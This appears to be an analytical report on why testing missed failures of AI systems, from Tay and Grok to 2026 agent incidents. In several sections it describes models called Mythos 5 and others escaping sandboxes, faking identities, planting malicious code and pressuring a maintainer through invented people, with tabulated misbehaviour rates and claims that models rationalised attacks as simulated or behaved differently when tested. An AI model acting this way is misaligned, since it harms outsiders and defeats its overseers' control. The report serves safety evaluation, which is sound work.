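After the incidents, Anthropic built a test in which an automated auditor simulated the internet and gave the model an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

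Anthropic built a second test from ordinary software work, with tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in the two tests.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
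| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If these rates are even roughly right, a very small test would have been enough to reveal the problem. Two runs with Mythos 5 would have had about a 97% chance of producing a severely harmful action, and ten runs with the much older Opus 4.6 would have had about a 90% chance.

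Finding the original incidents took far more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of exercises in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The fourth incident turned up in August among records this search had not covered. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The behaviour was very rare across all of Anthropic's tests, though common under particular conditions.

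Which models appear safe also differs between the two columns. Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises, but a developer who ran only the sandbox test would think the fault was completely gone.

Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because its auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, and that nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in use. In every severely harmful run, the model treated the situation as unreal in some way. The situation was indeed fake, and the auditor's messages may have given it away. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the computers were real but reasoned that the people were bots or actors.

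This last caveat matters less for Mythos 5 than for the newer models. Mythos 5 had also insisted that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet, so the same claim in a test gives little reason to think it would behave better outside the test. There is no such record for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

### The choice between two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on early environments designed to teach a model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. Anthropic had little evidence that these environments helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It left them out of the second version's training, and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions.

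The second version did slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between earlier runs, and the scores were still comparable to those of Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the environments a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned, and it no longer thinks the environments were a major cause of laziness.

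A later experiment supports this view. Researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of these environments. They then scored its biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. It averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic's decision resembles OpenAI's in April 2025, in that both companies gave more weight to people liking the model than to a weak sign of a problem. At OpenAI, the sign was testers' unease despite good scores. At Anthropic, it was slightly worse scores, although staff were happy with the model.

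It is harder to say whether more testing would have changed Anthropic's mind. If the variation came from chance in the evaluations, more conversations would have shown whether the drop was real. If it came from differences between training runs, Anthropic would have had to train several copies of each version to find out, at enormous cost. A test aimed at biased reasoning might have shown a larger gap, but the company was not tracking that trait closely at the time.

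### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download the tools they needed. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

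In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs, but it notes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

The problem appeared in nine of the 43 runs, or about 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used, so some runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. The usual sampling arithmetic assumes independent runs, so the 21% rate does not imply that a tester who tried ten such exercises would probably have seen the problem.

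AISI partly blames the conditions. Errors in the instructions sometimes led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the errors do not fully explain its behavior. AISI also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. OpenAI had described its long-running model only five days before the trouble began.

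In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported on simulated repeats of the exercise. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its human targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

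This is sound advice, because a developer could otherwise explain away almost any bad result in an artificial test. But it leaves open how to interpret a good result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested.

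Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as the institute's study, confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine runs. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company called this conduct severe. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must keep a model from causing harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

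### Where all three explanations apply

The four questions about warnings, names, frequency and later detection give mixed answers in every case.

| Case | Warning beforehand | Trait already named | How common | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Similar cheating in training | Yes, in milder forms | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses for attempts to get round restrictions | Monitored internal use |
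| OpenAI's long-running model | None that OpenAI has described | In general terms | No published rate | Monitored internal use, then tests built from the incidents |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Milder cases, and a small drop in scores for Mythos 5 | Yes | About 1 in 23,500 runs, but 82% for Mythos 5 in the new test | A huge search of records, then a small new test |
| The UK institute's tests | Published accounts of similar behaviour | Yes | 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 | A security alert, then simulated repeats |

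Too little effort contributed most clearly to the Mythos Preview case, where the review was limited to 24 hours. It also contributed to the problems in Mythos 5's training, where there was a backlog of unchecked environments. The choice between the two versions is a weaker example, because Anthropic looked at the drop in scores and had some reason to think it was due to chance.

The measurement explanation fits Mythos 5 better. Anthropic had named the faults and already used impossible tasks in its coding tests, so extending them to cybersecurity would have taken little imagination. Once it did, the fault appeared in most runs. The measurement explanation also covers part of OpenAI's case, because a company that builds a model for long tasks has good reason to test it on them.

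The limits of finite search account for the particular combinations of conditions that testing missed. Nobody planned for a model to learn that it was offline, find itself online and then lose its target. Suppose a developer lists 20 conditions that might make an agent misbehave, such as an impossible task, a misleading instruction or a tool that stops working. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of them, and testing each combination 150 times would take 171,000 runs, some of them more than a day long.

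Tests built from incidents do not remove this problem. After the trouble with Mythos Preview, Anthropic added tests for reckless behaviour, some starting from real sessions that had gone wrong, but they still missed problems in Mythos 5. However, a developer doesn't have to treat all 1,140 combinations as equally likely to cause trouble. Impossible tasks had already led models to cheat in training and in coding tests, so it was sensible to start testing with combinations that included one.

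## Which explanation each documented case supports

Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute published enough about the agent failures of 2026 for outsiders to argue over their causes. Five other well-known failures, from 2016 to 2025, are less well documented. For most of them, the main source on the testing is a statement the company wrote within days of the failure.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because of its offensive tweets. In a post titled *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft wrote that it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for the one that a group of users found on the first day. The post does not describe the weakness they exploited or list the attacks that testers had tried.

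Outsiders therefore can't tell whether testers tried this kind of attack too few times or never tried it. The limits of finite search explain the failure poorly, because strangers found the weakness within hours. Microsoft argued that it could not fully predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", according to MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*. That is true of misuse in general, but a bot on Twitter was likely to meet hostile users.

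### Gemini's pictures of people

At the start of February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. About three weeks later, historically inaccurate pictures showing people of implausible ethnicities spread widely online. Google paused the feature that Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, a football player, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range would be wrong, such as those for a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

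Google's post promises extensive testing before the feature returns but describes none before the launch, so the public record doesn't show which explanation fits. Google had pushed the model to vary the people it showed, and a natural check would have been to try requests for which the people should not vary. The measurement explanation fits if Google never ran such a check, and the effort explanation fits if it ran one and launched anyway.

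### AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above ordinary Google search results. Google ran an earlier version as an experiment for a year before opening the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024 (9to5Google, 2024). Google's *AI Overviews* also mentions red teaming, evaluations on samples of typical queries and trials on a share of real search traffic.

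Within two weeks, users were sharing absurd answers. When somebody asked how many rocks to eat, the feature relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. It also drew on forum jokes, such as advice to use glue to keep cheese on pizza.

In its defence, Google said that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. If so, a sample of typical queries would almost certainly have missed the question. Google also found violations of its content policy on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. By the rule of three, a tester sampling such queries at random would need about 21 million for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that rare. However, the figure covers content that is harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so it is a poor measure of how often the answers were merely wrong. It also counts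 each query once, however many people typed it.

The same post weakens the defence. Google wrote that its other search features also misread queries and web pages, and struggle when few good pages exist on a topic, a problem known as a "data void". So Google knew about this kind of fault, even if it didn't know of these examples. A tester with a list of silly questions and a few satirical websites might have found it quickly. Google needed only a couple of weeks of users' examples to make more than a dozen improvements.

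The limits of finite search therefore explain why testing missed the particular questions, and a failure to measure the trait explains why it missed the feature's trouble with satire. Confidence in this conclusion is low because Google may have tested for satire without saying so.

### Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of X (formerly Twitter) tag it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

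xAI published a detailed timeline. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update accidentally added a set of old instructions to those that Grok already received. One told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Staff saw bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X that afternoon, after 16 hours.

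xAI says that it evaluates each new model and tests it again once it is connected to X, including by red teaming and by trying Grok's instructions with the range of personas found there. But it does not say that anyone ran these later tests on this update. After the repair, staff simulated the posts that had triggered the failure and added new checks before release. On this account, xAI had suitable tests but the change reached users without going through them, which supports the effort explanation.

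The company also had a warning from an incident in May, which it blamed on an "unauthorized modification." It promised then that nobody would be able to change Grok's instructions without review. In questions published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, lawmakers asked what had happened to those checks and whether testing had shown any sign of antisemitism before the update.

Others doubt xAI's account of the cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed to an instruction that xAI deliberately added over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) did not believe that this line alone could have had such an effect, and suspected that xAI had also trained the model further. He added that xAI should have tested even an innocent-looking change before releasing it.

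Musk's explanations varied. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The second explanation is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the underlying model.

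If the model itself was at fault, xAI's tests of the model missed the problem, which makes the measurement explanation more likely. Outsiders can't check this because they have only the company's own account of its tests. Nolan (2025) observed in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI did not publish a system card even for the new model it released that same week.

### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

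In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. The model might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their claim that the company had tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts".

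OpenAI's documents partly support this claim. According to its system card for GPT-5, the conversations in OpenAI's standard tests for disallowed content did not have many turns, and its recent models got almost perfect scores. A newer set of tests used many-turn conversations. The complaint, as reported by PPC Land, compares GPT-4o's 100% on single prompts about self-harm with its 73.5% on the newer set. That comparison probably overstates the effect of length, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the newer conversations as less straightforward as well as longer.

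The measurement explanation fits this case well. OpenAI had long tested how its models handle self-harm, but mostly in short exchanges, and another year of those tests would have produced more scores near 100%. It also had reason to test longer conversations, because Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, had gone wrong in them in 2023.

The rarity of such conversations is a weak defense of OpenAI, because testers can write them instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but it also estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in the spring of 2025, that would be about 750,000 people.

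The parents also allege in their complaint, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible". In another case, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman cut months of safety testing to a week. OpenAI maintains that the week was enough for the tests it ran. With more time, a red team might well have held some long conversations, but the existing tests would not have prompted anyone to do so.

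According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 messages in their son's chats for self-harm content while he was using ChatGPT. If so, monitoring after release detected signs of danger, but nobody acted on them in time.

### The cases side by side

The table adds the cases from Bing Chat onwards that have a fuller record. "Effort", "measurement" and "limits" stand for the three explanations.

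| Case | Warning beforehand | Trait already named | How common, or how soon found | What caught it afterwards | Best-supported explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | None known | Abuse in general | Within a day | No published test | Effort or measurement | Low |
| Bing Chat (2023) | A user's complaint, OpenAI's reported advice | In general terms | About a week | One long conversation | Effort, some measurement | Medium |
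| Gemini's pictures (2024) | Not known | Not known | About three weeks | No published test | No verdict possible | – |
| AI Overviews (2024) | None described | Yes, from other search features | Within two weeks | Users' examples | Measurement and limits | Low |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Some testers' unease | Yes | Days | New sycophancy tests | Measurement, some effort | High |
| Grok (2025) | An incident in May | Yes | Hours | Simulated posts | Effort | Medium |
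| ChatGPT's long conversations (2025) | Bing Chat's long sessions | Yes | Over a year after GPT-4o's launch | New tests with long conversations | Measurement | Fairly high |
| Goblins in GPT-5.1 (2025) | None | No | Months | Word counts | Limits | Medium |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 (2025) | None known | No | The most common misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's study | Replayed conversations | Effort, with a very new method | Low |
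| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Similar cheating in training | In milder forms | Under 1 in 10,000 responses | Monitored staff use | Effort and limits | Medium |
| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | None described | In general terms | No published rate | Monitored staff use | Measurement and limits | Low |
| Anthropic's four incidents (2026) | Milder cases | Yes | 1 in 23,500 runs, but 82% for Mythos 5 in a new test | A huge search, then a small test | Measurement, some limits | Medium |
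| The UK institute's tests (2026) | Published accounts of similar behaviour | Yes | 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 | Simulated repeats | Measurement | Low |

Several of these classifications depend on what counts as effort. A critic could fairly argue that OpenAI made too little effort if it didn't write an obvious test, in which case the GPT-4o update and the failures in long conversations would both support the effort explanation. This report classifies them as measurement failures because running the existing tests for longer would still have missed both faults, which matters to a company trying to prevent a repeat.

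With Bing Chat, the unread complaint matters more than the missing test, because a trial had already produced similar replies.

Calculator hacking is the hardest case to classify, because a developer is hardly careless for not using a technique that barely exists. If effort means effort with the tools available at the time, the weak form of the limits explanation fits this case better.

The verdict in the row on the UK institute's tests is about Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5, which had not shown how far the model would go. Anthropic's own incidents involved the same fault, so the two rows are not independent evidence for the measurement explanation.

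### Which failures reach the public

The goblins are the only case that supports the limits explanation and neither of the others. This is weak evidence against the limits explanation, because the documented cases are not a representative sample of the faults that testing misses.

The list depends on which failures have been disclosed. Eight of the thirteen cases mainly concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and much of the evidence comes from those companies' own reports. A company that investigates its failures and publishes the results will seem to have more of them than one that doesn't. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely on reports that people submit, so they can't include failures that nobody outside the company knows about.

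The list also leaves out most of testing's successes. Suppose testers find 190 of a model's 200 serious faults and the developer fixes them. The public will hear about some of the other ten and may conclude that the testing was useless. System cards record a few of the faults that testing caught. For example, OpenAI's pre-release tests found that the main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech. OpenAI noted that another of its models performed about as badly, promised improvements and released GPT-5 knowing about the problem.

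Some failures on public lists may never have happened. Google said many screenshots of AI Overviews were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Mowshowitz pointed out that people had selected the worst of Grok's replies and partly engineered them, and that a post could contain invisible instructions. He still thought the replies were extremely bad.

The most important gap concerns rare faults. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 people who meet a fault posts about it. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 will affect 100,000 conversations a day and produce about ten posts on the first day. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10 million will affect ten a day and produce about one post every three years, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model.

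If the chatbot had 300 such rare faults, it would fail about 3,000 times a day, yet hardly anyone would see a pattern. To outside observers, it would look much like a chatbot with only three such faults. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about common faults from a list of famous failures, but very little about how many rare ones remain.

Rare faults sometimes become public. People will look hard for a funny one, as they did with AI Overviews, and a death may lead to a lawsuit that reveals a company's records. But a fault that is rare, dull and moderately harmful, such as slightly wrong advice about a tax form, could go unnoticed for as long as the model is in use.

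### Hindsight and self-interest

Four days after Tay's launch, The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) called the outcome "entirely predictable". It may have been, but a claim made after the event is weak evidence of that. A record from before the release is better evidence. Such records exist for sycophancy, which researchers had already measured and OpenAI had a written rule against, and for failures in long conversations, which had already occurred with Bing Chat. The Loop cited no such record for Tay.

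Events can also surprise people who expect the worst. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that if somebody had predicted in 2005 that a company would accidentally make an AI call itself MechaHitler, he would have thought they were too keen to show off their pessimism. But forecasting twenty years ahead is much harder than checking a chatbot's new instructions the night before they go live.

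Tests designed with hindsight can make a failure look easier to catch than it was. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from new tests on mental health and emotional reliance. The August version of GPT-5's main chat model gave acceptable replies 27% of the time on mental health and 51% on emotional reliance, while the October version scored 93% and 98%. But OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was almost bound to do poorly. The results show that it had these faults, but not that a test written in July by someone who had not seen those cases would have produced such low scores.

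One way around the problem is to ask reviewers before each launch what they expect to go wrong, and to keep their answers sealed until users have had the model for some months. Each reviewer's list would have to be short, because a reviewer who made 1,000 predictions could claim to have foreseen almost anything.

Companies and plaintiffs also have reasons to slant their accounts. A company looks better if nobody could have foreseen the fault. After the trouble with AI Overviews, Google wrote that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". In a letter to lawmakers, xAI called Grok's posts the result of "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider, which suggests a single mistake rather than a weakness in its testing. Plaintiffs have the opposite interest, because a negligence claim usually depends on showing that the harm was foreseeable. The Raines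 say in their complaint that their son's death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case".

Admissions are more credible when they hurt the speaker. OpenAI gained little by admitting that its safeguards weaken over time, and Anthropic gained little by calling its training decision a mistake. Musk's remark about garbage in the foundation model also embarrassed xAI, but in the same post he promised the next model would be much better.

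### Why one more test would always have been enough

After each failure, critics can usually describe a test that would have caught it. Even if they are right every time, the developer may still miss the next fault.

Suppose a chatbot can go wrong in 10,000 kinds of situation, each of which needs its own test, and the developer has the resources for 1,000 tests. If the next fault is equally likely to lie in any of these situations, the developer has a 10% chance of catching it. Each time the developer misses a fault, critics name the missing test and the developer adds it. After 50 failures and 50 additions, the developer has 1,050 tests and a 10.5% chance of catching the next fault. A test existed that would have caught each fault, but the developer could not have run enough tests to cover every situation.

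Real faults cluster more than the faults in this example, so learning from past cases helps more than the example suggests. Long interactions caused trouble for Bing Chat in 2023, for ChatGPT in 2025 and for agents in 2026. A developer that had learned from Bing to test every later model deep into long sessions would have had a good chance of catching the ChatGPT fault. Tay and Grok both picked up hateful language from people on the same social network, nine years apart.

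Even a well-known kind of fault can still outlast several rounds of new tests. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It later began testing with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.4 system card that it did so because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange and some older tests had become too easy. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. Since a score above 95% cannot rise by half, the later test must have been harder, and the model must have been failing a large part of it before the improvement.

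A track record could count against the limits explanation if it were built carefully. Before each launch, the developer would have to publish which faults it had tested for and how thoroughly, and independent researchers would seal their own predictions. After the launch, people with access to real conversations would search for serious faults instead of waiting for complaints.

The faults they found would then help distinguish between the explanations. If most were of kinds the developer had already tested for, it probably needed to test more or take the results more seriously. If most appeared only in the researchers' sealed predictions, the developer was failing to measure traits that others could name. If most appeared on neither list, even though both lists were good and the testing was extensive, that would support the limits explanation. That explanation would be weaker if many releases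 in a row, including some with major new abilities, produced no serious surprises.

Such a record would take years to become convincing. Ten releases in a row without a serious surprise would still be consistent with a 26% chance of one at each launch, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. OpenAI began one by registering forecasts for GPT-5.4 and searching for new faults afterwards, but that covers only a single release.
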